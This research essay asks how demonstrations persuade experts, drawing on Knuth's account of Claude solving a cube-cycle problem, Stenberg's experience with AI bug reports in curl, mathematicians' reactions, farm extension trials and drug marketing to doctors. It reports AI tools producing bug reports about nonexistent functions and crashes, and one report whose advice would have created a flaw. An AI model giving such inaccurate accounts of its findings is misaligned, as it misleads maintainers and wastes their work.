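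The problem uses a cube-shaped grid with *m* points along each edge. Three one-way arrows lead from each point to its neighbours, and an arrow that leaves one side of the cube comes back in at the opposite side. The task is to find a method, for any *m* above 2, of dividing all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had solved it for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for sizes up to 16. Stappers then gave the problem to Claude. About an hour later, on its 31st approach, Claude produced a rule that worked for every odd size it tried. Stappers checked the rule for all odd sizes up to 101, and Knuth proved that it works for every odd size.

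Knuth heard about the solution from Stappers and did not use the model or watch it work. But he knew from his own efforts how hard the problem was, and he could check the answer completely. He had to rely on Stappers for an account of how the model had performed. Stappers had restarted it after errors and repeatedly reminded it to record its progress. When he asked it to try even sizes, it got stuck and eventually could not run its own programs correctly. Within days, other people had used OpenAI models to find and prove a solution for even sizes.

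He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days", and called the solution a dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving. This is an update about what AI can do now, and he wrote nothing in the note about AI's dangers or its future. He also did not say what his new opinions were, and he ended by asking readers not to write to him about the subject so that he could get back to his book. His earlier verdict may not have been a mistake, since ChatGPT was much weaker in 2023.

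Stories like this spread because a famous sceptic has changed his mind. An expert who sees a model fail on a problem and goes back to work has little reason to write about it, and fewer people would share the story. So we can't learn from collecting these stories what share of experts are persuaded by a demonstration in their own field. We also can't rule out that a convert was already changing their mind. Knuth had seen three years of AI news since his first test, and nobody recorded what he believed the day before Stappers wrote to him. We also don't know how he would have reacted to a well-argued forecast that a model would soon solve problems like his.

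### A maintainer's running record

Daniel Stenberg is a better witness in one respect, because he has written about AI's failures in his field as regularly as its successes. He leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, and his team receives reports from people who think they have found security flaws in it.

By 2025, many of those reports were AI-written nonsense, describing functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. LWN, a news site about free software, reports his estimate that the share of reports revealing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. But even while he complained about these reports, he argued against banning AI because he thought it might yet prove useful, according to the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen.

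In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent Daniel Stenberg a long list of possible bugs that AI-assisted tools had found in curl's code. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings" in a post that Willison reproduces in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. Stenberg's team already ran several conventional code analysers continuously and fixed everything they flagged. He wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that the new list still contained more than 200 possible problems and led to about 50 fixes. He could open the code and see that the bugs were real. Even so, he described the tools as "more evolution than revolution", and he still did not use AI in his own programming apart from occasional small experiments.

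For a while, Stenberg was receiving both very good and very bad reports made with AI. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws to try to reduce the flood of bad reports. By then, it had fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools had found, according to his slides from a talk that winter.

Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 because it was good at finding security flaws. Stenberg signed up for access but never got it, and eventually accepted an offer to have someone else run the scan. He reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the scan found one vulnerability. In an excerpt on bubbles.town, he concludes that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools.

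A single test can also make software look safer than it is, because another AI system may find flaws that the first one missed. In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and a tool from OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. Within days, a system from another company, AISLE, found six more vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort works for AISLE and has an obvious interest in the comparison.

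By October the nonsense had largely gone, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that reports made with AI were now "typically accurate and correct" and that his team could not responsibly ignore them. The following month, an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts: five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He was also considering leaving the scheme because the flaws were so trivial.

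Stenberg's opinion has risen and fallen with the quality of the reports he receives, and it is usually about a particular tool. We hope experts respond to evidence this way, but it is not a conversion. He has changed how curl handles reports several times, mainly because of their number and quality, and he didn't need to take a view on where AI is heading or how dangerous it will be to make those changes.

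### Mathematicians in 2026

In 2026, mathematicians saw AI do the central task of their profession. AI disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and OpenAI announced ten more advances in mathematics and computer science in August. In September, AI generated a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Between 17 September and 8 October, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 other graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*).

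That is a large change in a short time, but the survey does not show how many mathematicians feel this way. The students, who describe it as an informal temperature check, circulated it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and people upset by AI had more reason to fill it in. The survey also asked about careers, and some respondents, whatever they think of AI's proofs, may plan to leave because universities are likely to hire fewer people.

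In the written answers, people's own trials of AI were only loosely connected to what they expected. One respondent asked a model to prove a small lemma and got back a faulty proof and a claim about citations that the model could not produce. They called this "a complete and utter waste of time and money", but still thought AI would have an outsized influence on their career, because people would assume they used it. Another had become more productive with AI but also "much more pessimistic about the future", because they thought it might soon overtake them at their remaining tasks. A few worried more about whether humanity would survive AI than about mathematics, but did not say that AI's mathematical results had led them to that view.

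Others who had used AI were more optimistic. Earlier that summer, a journalist interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about their own work in the near future, and a fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways and seemed to expect it to keep complementing human talent. But the interviews included prominent professors, who have less to fear from a shrinking job market, and also came before the Navier–Stokes announcement. The difference could therefore be due to seniority, a few weeks of news, or who chose to answer.

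Opinions in this field go out of date quickly. In March, a doctoral student wrote in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that others should not worry too much, but warned that this advice might already be wrong by the time they read it. Almost all replies to the graduate students' survey came before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions.

Experts who had seen these results still found it hard to predict the next ones. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the institute's panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In autumn 2026, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem,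 in about 2050. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved it a month later. Tao had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and had seen a year of AI results in his own field, but his estimate was about 24 years too late.

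## What did farm demonstrations achieve, and under what conditions?

In 1902 the US Department of Agriculture opened demonstration farms in the South to show farmers how to grow more on the land they had. Bulletins and short courses had failed to change how most of them worked. Seaman Knapp, a former college president, oversaw the farms, and paid managers ran them. According to the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *The History of Extension* (2002), Knapp soon had doubts because he expected farmers to see the results and say, "We could do that too if we had the government backing us."

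### The Porter farm

Knapp had already seen subsidised demonstrations succeed. He had once managed a company trying to sell a huge tract of land in Louisiana, where local cattlemen told every visitor that the soil was too poor for crops. The company paid a few good farmers from the Midwest to settle there, one in each township. After they had raised crops for two or three years, the land sold easily. The subsidy did no harm because buyers only wanted to know whether the land could grow crops at all. Southern farmers in 1902 wanted to know whether new methods would pay on a farm like theirs, and a farm with a government budget was poor evidence of that.

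In early 1903 Knapp described his plan for unsubsidised farms to a railway president from Terrell, Texas, and the town invited Knapp to explain it. Local businessmen raised $900 to cover any losses. Walter Porter, who farmed nearby, agreed to work about 70 acres of his own land as Knapp instructed and to keep records of costs and yields. At the end of the year he reported making $700 more than he would have with his old methods. Kittrell's *Result demonstration technique* puts the guarantee at $1,000 and adds that the season was worse than average. Knapp had recommended only practices that the best farmers already used.

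Porter's result was more informative than a government farm's because he was a neighbour working his own land with a farmer's ordinary resources and no money from Washington. A government farm might do well even if its methods were useless to anyone without a government budget, so its success was almost no evidence that they would work for other farmers. Porter's success was much harder to explain that way. The guarantee could only compensate him for a bad harvest, so it could not have produced his success. It did weaken his example a little, because neighbours who copied him would have to bear their own losses.

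Knapp (1908) explains in *Farmers' Cooperative Demonstration Work in Its Relation to Rural Improvement* that the farmer does the work himself because "his neighbors believe that what he has done they can do". Knapp thought farmers insisted on seeing results because people had so often deceived them. He quotes an Alabama farmer who had grown cotton for more than 40 years and tried the new methods on two acres "not to be contrary". The two acres yielded a bale and a half an acre, while the rest of his land yielded little more than a third of a bale. The next year he used the methods on his whole farm, and said he had been a good cotton planter for only one year.

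The Alabama farmer's trial was in one way better evidence than Porter's, because he compared two methods on one farm in one season, while Porter's $700 came from comparing his harvest with a hypothetical one. Both accounts, however, come from people who believed in the programme. About 7,000 farmers enrolled in 1904, and their cotton yields were usually at least double the local average, but they had volunteered and may have been better farmers to begin with. Those who ran demonstration plots also received free seed and fertiliser, so Knapp's programme had already moved away from the conditions that made Porter's trial convincing.

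The Secretary of Agriculture also inspected the farms at Terrell in late 1903, and decided that Knapp's approach could help against the boll weevil, a beetle that was ruining cotton growers further south. Congress then voted $250,000 to fight the weevil. A mass meeting in Dallas had already called for twice as much, so Congress might have voted the money without the visit. In 1914 Congress funded a national extension service, which brings research findings to farmers through agents, field days and trial plots.

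Knapp later said that a man may doubt what he hears and possibly what he sees, but cannot doubt what he does himself. Economists have since tested all three claims in randomised trials.

### Field days in Odisha

The clearest success comes from Odisha, a state in eastern India where floods often destroy rice. In *Farmer Field Days and Demonstrator Selection for Increasing Technology Adoption*, Emerick and Dar tested ways of spreading Swarna-Sub1, a rice that survives flooding. It is otherwise almost the same as Swarna, which about three-quarters of the farmers already grew. In May 2014 the researchers gave each of 100 villages 25 kilograms of Swarna-Sub1 seed, enough for a few farmers to try.

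In November, while that first crop was still standing, a local charity held field days in 50 villages that the researchers had picked at random. At these two-hour meetings, the charity's staff explained how the new rice differed from the old and showed photographs of the two after a flood. The farmers who had grown it described their experience, and where possible everyone walked out to look at a plot. On average 41 farmers came, or about 59% of the village's rice-growing households.

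The following May, sales teams went door to door offering the seed at about the market price. In villages without a field day, 30% of farmers bought some, compared with 42% in villages with one. This is the 40% increase that people often quote, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from three to 21 percentage points. The poorest farmers responded most. The researchers measured purchases, which are stronger evidence than stated beliefs. J-PAL's *Seed Fairs for the Diffusion of New Crop Varieties in India*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, puts the cost at about $200 a village and the benefit at about $261 after one season.

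It is less clear why the field days succeeded. Almost 80% of farmers in the other villages had already heard of the seed, so the field days did not work mainly by telling people it existed. They raised scores on a seven-question quiz by only about a quarter of a correct answer. We also cannot be confident that seeing the crop persuaded people. At 29% of the field days nobody saw a plot, because none of the farmers growing the rice had come. The field days also affected farmers who had grown the rice themselves, who presumably had little to learn from looking at it again. Emerick and Dar suggest that people may have benefited from hearing from an outside organisation or from other farmers. A field day combines a demonstration with a talk and a public discussion, and this trial cannot separate their effects.

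The purchases were also small. Field days raised sales of a single five-kilogram packet by 59%, but the increase in larger purchases was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly everyone who bought seed bought one or two packets, enough for 10% to 40% of their land. Like the Alabama farmer with his two acres, they could try the seed after a modest change of mind and decide after the next harvest whether to plant more. Farmers needed a seller, too. When surveyors later visited every rice-growing household in the villages, only 14% were growing the new variety, because most people did not know where to get it.

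### Hearing, seeing and doing

A trial in Bangladesh comes closer to testing the parts of Knapp's saying separately. *Learning from Self and Learning from Others* (Kondylis, Loeser and colleagues, 2023) studied groups of about 25 farmers in 110 villages on a coast where salty floods damage crops. Extension agents promoted new flood-resistant seeds, mainly of lentils and other pulses, to every group, and local markets sold them. A quarter of the villages received nothing more. In another quarter, one farmer also received enough seed and fertiliser for a 0.4-hectare demonstration plot. In the remaining villages, the agents divided the same package among up to four farmers with adjoining plots, or among up to twelve who each tried the seed on their own land.

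In villages where farmers were only told about the seeds, without demonstrations, about 3% adopted them over the next two years. Demonstrations of any kind raised that by 4.5 percentage points, to between 7% and 8%. Adoption rose much more where many farmers had tried the seed themselves. In the first year after the demonstrations, it was 6.5 points higher in villages with up to twelve demonstrators than in villages with one. Kondylis and colleagues estimate that running a demonstration taught a farmer seven times as much as knowing one more person who had run one. But farmers usually knew several such people, so roughly half of what they learned came from others.

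So far this supports Knapp, but the advantage of having many demonstrators had disappeared by the second year. The researchers attribute this to the noisy results from one small plot in one season. A farmer may have a good harvest because of the weather and adopt a seed that does not suit the farm, or have a bad one and reject a seed that does. When more people tried the seed, more were misled by such results, and many later gave it up. In the researchers' model, farmers who adopted the seed by mistake lost so much that the demonstrations left farmers worse off overall, even though the seed was better than they had first expected. The model also suggests that clearer information from the extension agents would have turned the loss into a gain. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but it is reasonable to warn that people may be too sure of what they learn from their own trials.

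In Mozambique, training farmers in a new technique changed their own practice but had little effect on their neighbours. The extension service there relies on contact farmers to learn a method and pass it on. *Seeing is believing* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) tested whether better-trained contact farmers would spread a new technique further. All the villages had contact farmers and the same extension agents, but in some villages the contact farmers also attended a three-day course. Many more of the trained contact farmers then used the technique on their own land, but their neighbours, who could watch them do it, mostly carried on as before. A preliminary report on the demonstration plots, also titled *Seeing is Believing*, found one exception, among women who had a female contact farmer. They adopted 10% more of the recommended techniques.

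A third trial, in Malawi, compared two ways of teaching farmers a package of methods for restoring exhausted soil, which is much harder to learn than using a new seed. Field days lasted one day and included no practical work, while on season-long plots groups of farmers grew a crop together from planting to harvest. Maertens, Michelson and Nourani report in *How do farmers learn from extension services* that farmers who worked on the plots planned to adopt more parts of the package than those invited only to a field day. The farmers may not have carried out those plans.

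The findings about the Malawian field days changed between versions of the study. Maertens and Michelson's *Learning about Integrated Soil Fertility Practices* (2016), an early version covering 250 villages, reported that field days increased both knowledge and plans to adopt. The journal version, as Emerick and Dar describe it, found no effect on either learning or adoption. 3ie's brief on the trial, *Strengthening soil management practices and access to markets amongst smallholder farmers* (2020), concludes that field days may not help unless organisers plan them carefully and let farmers take part.

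Maertens and colleagues suggest that farmers learn in two stages. Farmers first judge how much a method could raise their yields, based largely on their own experience and what they see locally, and then decide how much effort to spend learning it. A short visit might help with the first stage even if it is useless for the second. *Hands in the soil for tech adoption* (2020), a summary from CEOS, a research centre at the University of Illinois, says that field days might influence beliefs about profit even though farmers learn more from plots.

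This could also explain why a two-hour meeting was enough in Odisha. Those farmers only had to swap one seed for a nearly identical one, so once they thought it worthwhile, they had almost nothing left to learn. Emerick and Dar make a similar point about their narrow message. They also cite a Kenyan trial in which field days about improving the soil seemed to increase adoption a lot, but the effect could have been due to chance and did not justify the cost. The benefit of soil treatments varies from farm to farm, so a good result on one plot is weaker evidence about the next.

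### Whom do farmers believe?

Knapp's preference for a neighbour over an official has some experimental support. *Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014) reports an experiment in Malawi that varied who explained two new techniques to a village. The techniques were pit planting, which only about 12% of farmers had heard of, and a way of making compost. The teacher was a government extension worker in some villages, and in others a "lead farmer" or a group of five "peer farmers" whom the village had chosen as typical of its members. The researchers also offered some randomly chosen teachers a reward for good results.

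Farmers were most persuaded by people who worked under conditions like their own. The researchers had expected this, and their Devpolicy article *Can social networks lead to more cost effective aid* (2013) explains why. Earlier programmes usually relied on farmers with more education and experience and better connections, who seem ideal for spreading news. But the other farmers in a village know that what works for the best farmer may not work for them.

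Typical farmers also needed a reason to teach others. IPA's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary from the organisation that carried out the trial in 168 villages, reports that peer farmers had the biggest effect when they could earn a reward. Without one, a farmer gains little by spending days teaching a useful method to others. Porter's example reached other farmers partly because Knapp and the businessmen of Terrell worked hard to publicise it.

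The Odisha trial is only weak evidence against this, because it compared ways of choosing the first growers rather than different kinds of grower. In a third of the villages, an elected official distributed the rice seed, often to friends and relatives. In the others, villagers or members of women's groups decided together at a meeting. The meetings reduced favouritism but did not increase later sales, and Emerick and Dar can rule out a gain of more than about 10 percentage points from the village meetings. But the farmers whom officials favoured were otherwise much like those chosen at the meetings, so the trial shows little about what would happen if the first growers were much richer or more skilled than everyone else.

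A trial with private seed dealers is a bigger problem for Knapp's view, since dealers profit from every sale. *Private Input Suppliers as Information Agents for Technology Adoption in Agriculture* (Dar, de Janvry and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in India that compared telling dealers about a new seed variety with the usual approach, in which government agents inform farmers. Adoption was more than 50% higher when the dealers were told. They stocked the seed, told customers about it and increased adoption among farmers who had more to gain from it. The researchers think the dealers' most likely motive was to sell more.

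Farmers evidently don't dismiss everyone who has something to sell. A seed dealer who wants the same customers next year has a reason not to cheat them, and they will know by harvest whether the seed was bad. Other sellers' claims may be harder to check. Doctors, for instance, often cannot tell from a few patients whether a drug company's representative was right.

### What the seaweed farmers missed

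People can also carry out a trial on their own land and learn nothing from it. Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein describe such a case in *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), a study of seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers grow seaweed by tying small pieces, known as pods, to lines in shallow water. Many had done this for years and watched other parts of the work closely, but they did not keep track of the pods' starting size, which turned out to matter a great deal.

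The researchers tested pods of different sizes on the farmers' own plots. The trials met all of Knapp's conditions, because the farmers could see results from their own crop on their own land. Even with access to the results, the farmers changed what they did only after the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out how pod size had affected the harvest.

The researchers think this happens because people can't attend to everything, and so watch what they already believe is important. Someone who thinks pod size is irrelevant does not record it, so never learns that it matters. Long experience does little to correct this, because it consists of years of watching the same things. An expert may be an excellent judge of whether a demonstration succeeded and still miss the detail that explains why.

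Farmers watching a demonstration therefore need someone to point out what matters. In Odisha the charity's staff did this with photographs of the two kinds of rice after a flood, and farmers in the field-day villages became about 55% more likely to know how long the new rice could survive under water. But the person who points things out also has some control over what the farmers learn. The seaweed researchers had measured every harvest and had nothing to sell, but their summary would have looked just as convincing to the farmers if it had left out the inconvenient plots.

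### Trial plots and ordinary farms

Researchers sometimes leave out inconvenient plots, and for respectable reasons. *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2020) examined trials of fertiliser packages for maize and soybeans with 336 farmers in 48 villages in western Kenya. Farmers managed the trial plots, but an agronomist led the planting, fertilising and harvesting, and a local contact checked on the plots every week. Villages nominated half of the farmers as good farmers, a common way to recruit for such trials, and the researchers chose the other half at random.

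The researchers divided the value of the extra crop by the cost of the package. A ratio below 1 means the farmer loses money, even before paying for extra labour. They calculated the ratio first by the methods agronomists often use, then without the usual corrections for failed crops, and finally for a typical farmer's ordinary fields.

| How the researchers calculated the return | Maize | Soybeans |
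|---|---|---|
| Agronomists' method, which corrects for missing plants and leaves out failed plots | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| All plots, with the harvest as it was | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Prediction for typical farmers under ordinary conditions | 4.2 | 0.6 |

On an ordinary farm, soybeans would probably lose money, while maize would return about four times the cost of the package. The agronomists' method made soybeans look like by far the better investment.

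Honest methods can produce the figure of 12.5. Agronomists who want to know what a fertiliser can do have good reason to exclude a plot that animals trampled, but the damage still reduces the farmer's harvest. The agronomists' method also corrected for missing soybean plants, which made up a third of the crop. Farmers looked after the trial plots better than their other fields. People with poor results also tend to leave trials that last several seasons. Counting only the farmers who stayed for all three seasons would have exaggerated the gain by 28% for maize and 64% for soybeans.

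The same corrections that ruined the case for soybeans slightly strengthened the case for maize, so no fixed discount would suit all trial results. This was partly because farmers had chosen trial plots where the maize package was less effective than it would have been on their other land. The farmers' skill and wealth made little difference once the researchers had allowed for the soil and how the farmers treated the plots, so testing under ordinary conditions mattered more here than testing with ordinary farmers. The final row is a prediction from a statistical model, and farmers who adopted the soybean package might learn to look after it better or choose more suitable fields.

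A demonstration can spread a practice that does not pay. Laajaj and Macours (2025), in *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture*, followed Kenyan farmers for six seasons after inviting a random selection of them to join agricultural trials. Adoption rose steadily, although the farmers still made no profit several seasons later. The most skilled farmers experimented most and learned fastest, but they also made new mistakes. Using a new input well meant adjusting everything else they did. The farmers' persistence may have been a sensible investment in learning, or it may have been misplaced faith in the trials. Either way, the number of people a demonstration persuades is a poor measure of whether their new beliefs are true.

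### From crops to AI

Knapp's conditions can be applied fairly easily to showing experts what AI can do. An expert can bring a problem from their own work, use a version of the model that their organisation could obtain, and work without help from the AI company's engineers. Such a test is better evidence about everyday use than a polished presentation, for the same reason that Porter's farm was better evidence than a government one. The Kenyan trials are a reason to ask how many attempts failed and how much help the model received. Knuth's account of Claude's solution was useful partly because it included Stappers's restarts and reminders.

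When a demonstration is about a danger, the ordinary person whose abilities matter is the potential attacker. An official who wonders whether AI could help a beginner make a dangerous virus learns little from watching a virologist use it, and would learn more from a trial like Active Site's, with beginners and no teacher. A company's best engineers with an unlimited budget can still show that something is possible, as the subsidised farmers did in Louisiana, but not whether the people we worry about could do it.

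The farm trials don't show that demonstrations are more persuasive than forecasts, because none of them compared the two. The closest comparison is with the Bangladeshi villages where agents only promoted the seeds, but those agents were recommending seeds that were already in the shops. The trials also mostly measured what farmers bought, grew or planned to grow, which may not match what they believed.

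Farmers also find out whether they were right. The Alabama farmer risked two acres, compared them with the rest of his land, and could have gone back to his old methods the next spring. An official can test an AI tool in much the same way, by trying it on one program and checking what it finds before deciding whether to use it more widely. But if a demonstration convinces her that AI could help someone attack the power grid, she has no similar way to find out whether she is wrong. She may have to choose a policy years before anyone knows, and if the policy prevents the attack, it will look as though there was never any danger.

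## What does the marketing of drugs to doctors show about persuading experts?

A doctor who tries a new painkiller on a few patients learns much less than the Alabama farmer learned from his two acres, because pain often fades without treatment and some patients feel better because they expect to. Suppose the old painkiller helps 60% of patients, and a doctor who wonders whether the new one helps 70% gives it to five people and sees at least four improve. The chance of that result is 53% if the new drug helps 70% of patients and 34% if it helps 60%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which is weak evidence. Drug companies have nevertheless long encouraged doctors to run trials like this.

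### Inside a sales visit

Soumerai and Avorn (1990), in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*, used interviews with former drug sales representatives, and videotapes of them, to describe typical sales visits to doctors. A visit took five to eight minutes on average, and the representative spent most of it on one product. Fugh-Berman and Ahari (2007), in *Following the Script*, draw on Ahari's experience as a representative. Companies bought prescription records from pharmacies, matched them to doctors' names, and could see after each visit whether the doctor had begun to prescribe more of their drug.

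| Stage | What the representative does | How it may persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Checks what the doctor prescribes, and notes from earlier visits about family and hobbies | Relationship |
| Arrival | Brings food or small presents for the doctor and the receptionist | Gift |
| Message | Asks why the doctor uses a rival drug, concedes a point, then repeats a few advantages of the new one | Argument and reminder |
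| Sample | Leaves free packs and suggests trying them on the doctor's own patients | Demonstration and gift |
| Departure | Leaves a pen or mug with the drug's name on it | Reminder |
| Return visit | Asks how the patients did and talks over the good results | Relationship and reminder |

Only the sample is a demonstration, and it has some strengths, since the doctor tries the drug herself, in her own surgery, on patients she knows. Soumerai and Avorn quote a representative's pitch from 1982: "Try it, compare it for yourself, you'll like it better." They call such office trials scientifically invalid, because there are few patients, nobody picks them at random, and everyone knows who is getting the new drug. The representative's return visit adds more bias if the conversation dwells on the patients who improved. The invitation is also flattering, because it treats a busy family doctor as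 a researcher.

Doctors know that drug representatives are there to sell. In a survey of 2,608 doctors that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, about three-quarters found representatives' information useful, but only 9% called it very accurate. This caution may not keep marketing from influencing them. Soumerai and Avorn describe an earlier study of several drugs for which the advertising contradicted the scientific literature. It found that the beliefs of a large random sample of primary care doctors were closer to the advertising than to the literature. The study doesn't show that representatives were responsible, since doctors also see advertisements and hear from patients. However, it is one of the few studies in this field that measured what doctors believed.

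### Visits from people with nothing to sell

In *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, Avorn and Soumerai (1983) tested whether drug marketing techniques could improve prescribing, using a randomised trial with 435 doctors in four US states. They wanted the doctors to prescribe less of three kinds of drug: a weak painkiller that people could abuse, ineffective drugs for poor circulation, and an overused antibiotic. One group received well-designed colour brochures, which the researchers called "un-advertisements". Another received brochures and two short visits from a pharmacist, and a control group received neither.

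The doctors who had visits reduced their prescribing of these drugs by 14% compared with the control group. Those who had only brochures reduced it by about 4%, which could easily have been chance, according to a later review, *Improving Drug Prescribing in Primary Care* (Soumerai 2005). Of the doctors chosen for a visit, 92% agreed to one.

The 1983 trial is one of the clearest cases of experts responding to a person after barely responding to printed information, but the pharmacists did not demonstrate a drug at work. They talked, listened, and went through illustrated material. An official who changes her mind after an AI demonstration has usually also spent an hour with a knowledgeable person who answered her questions, and the trial suggests that the conversation alone could have had an effect.

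The visits may have changed what doctors prescribed without changing what they believed about the drugs. Before the trial, the researchers asked doctors why they prescribed as they did, and found that many already understood the pharmacology. Some prescribed a poor drug because patients asked for it, so the researchers produced leaflets for these doctors to give to patients, including one on which the doctor could prescribe a programme of walks instead of a circulation drug. A doctor who used that leaflet would have counted as a success without learning anything new about the drug.

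In Tennessee, a similar study found that brochures from the state medical society had no detectable effect on the prescribing of several antibiotics. Only a third of the doctors seemed to have kept the brochures. Visits from other doctors cut the number of prescriptions by 54% after a year and 29% by the end of the second year, while visits from pharmacists cut it by 34%. This resembles the finding from Malawi that farmers learn best from people like themselves, but the Tennessee researchers did not assign individual doctors to the groups at random. When they later sent doctors to talk to 185 heavy prescribers of the tranquilliser diazepam, overall use of the drug did not change.

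### How much better are visits than paper?

Later trials found smaller effects. *Educational outreach visits* (2007), a review by the Cochrane Collaboration, combined 69 randomised trials involving more than 15,000 health professionals. For prescribing, the median improvement was 4.8 percentage points. For example, if 50% of patients would have received the right drug without the visits, about 55% would receive it after them. The middle half of the results ran from 3.0 to 6.5 points, an unusually narrow range for this kind of research.

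*Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies published from 2007 to 2022. In the 36 with the lowest risk of bias, the median improvement was 4.0 points. Programmes that sent educators to see doctors one at a time achieved a significant change on 69% of the outcomes they measured, compared with 42% for other programmes. Visits on their own achieved one on 34%, half the rate of visits combined with something else, such as computer reminders or figures on the doctor's own prescribing. Avorn, a co-author of the review, helped to invent the method, but the result for visits on their own is unfavourable.

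Printed material has also done better than the 1983 trial suggests. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* reports a median improvement of 4 points from print alone, compared with nothing. The figure for visits is almost the same, but the two come from different trials with different doctors and aims, so we can't conclude that print works as well as visits.

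Rome and colleagues list some trials that come closer to a direct comparison. In 72 British practices, visits from pharmacists about antidepressants changed prescribing no more than guidelines sent by post. In 98 Irish clinics, researchers posted doctors a report on their own prescribing and visited some of them to discuss it. The visits made no significant difference to prescribing of antibiotics or heart drugs. But in Nepal, four short sessions with health workers increased correct treatment of children's diarrhoea by 48.5 points compared with usual care. Visits evidently have large effects in some settings, but doctors do not generally ignore what they read. The 1983 trial had an unusually favourable result, so it does not prove that experts need to be shown things in person.

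### What happens when hospitals restrict representatives?

Few companies would let researchers decide at random which doctors their representatives visit, so the evidence on commercial visits is mostly indirect. The best evidence comes from US teaching hospitals that began to restrict visits between 2006 and 2012. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the restrictions. Drugs that companies were promoting through visits had an average market share of 19.3% beforehand. The restrictions reduced that share by 1.67 percentage points relative to the other doctors, or about 9% of the original share. Drugs that representatives were not promoting gained 0.84 points.

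The results varied widely by drug and by centre. According to I.M. Matters (2017), a magazine for specialists in internal medicine, promoted drugs for insomnia, acid reflux and attention-deficit disorder each lost more than five points, while diabetes drugs and antipsychotics showed no clear change. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 centres that limited gifts, limited access and enforced the rules, but at only one of the eight other centres. This suggests that partial restrictions do little, though the strictest centres may also have been the keenest to change prescribing in other ways. Because the strictest centres restricted gifts and access together, the study can't separate the effect of what representatives said from the effect of their gifts.

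Adair and Holmgren (2005) tested the effect of free samples alone in *Do drug samples influence resident prescribing behavior?*. They followed 29 doctors in training at an inner-city clinic for six months and recorded 390 decisions to start a drug. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, agreed not to use the samples. Doctors who could use samples chose an unadvertised drug 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the others, and an over-the-counter drug 25% of the time, compared with 39%.

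With only 29 doctors, a few unusual ones could have affected the result, but the result fits the companies' own reasons for giving samples away. It doesn't show that the samples persuaded anyone that the advertised drugs were better. A doctor has good reason to give a patient with little money whatever is free, and Fugh-Berman and Ahari write that patients who start on a sample almost always go on to a prescription for the same drug. A free trial can therefore create a habit without teaching the doctor much. The same could happen in a government office that gets a few months of free access to an AI model and builds its work around the model.

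### Do representatives inform doctors?

Companies defend the visits as a quick way for overworked doctors to learn about new drugs, and there is some evidence for this. *Measuring the Informative and Persuasive Roles of Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (Ching and Ishihara, 2012) separates information from persuasion by studying a blood-pressure medicine that two companies sold in Canada under different names, Zestoretic and Prinzide. Facts about the medicine should increase sales of both brands, while a representative's persuasion should help only the brand he is selling. By this measure, information was mainly responsible for growing demand for the medicine itself, and persuasion mainly affected which brand doctors chose. Ching and Ishihara concluded that restricting visits could harm patients by slowing doctors' learning. Their result depends on the assumption that persuasion does not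 also make doctors more willing to prescribe the medicine in general.

Marquardt (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion from eight large campaigns and the prescriptions of doctors treating patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. It found little support for the idea that visits work mainly by teaching doctors about a drug's quality, although it could not rule out some learning. The two studies examined different drugs and countries, and both had to use prescriptions to infer what doctors had learned. It is reasonable to think that visits convey some information, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of their effect comes from that information.

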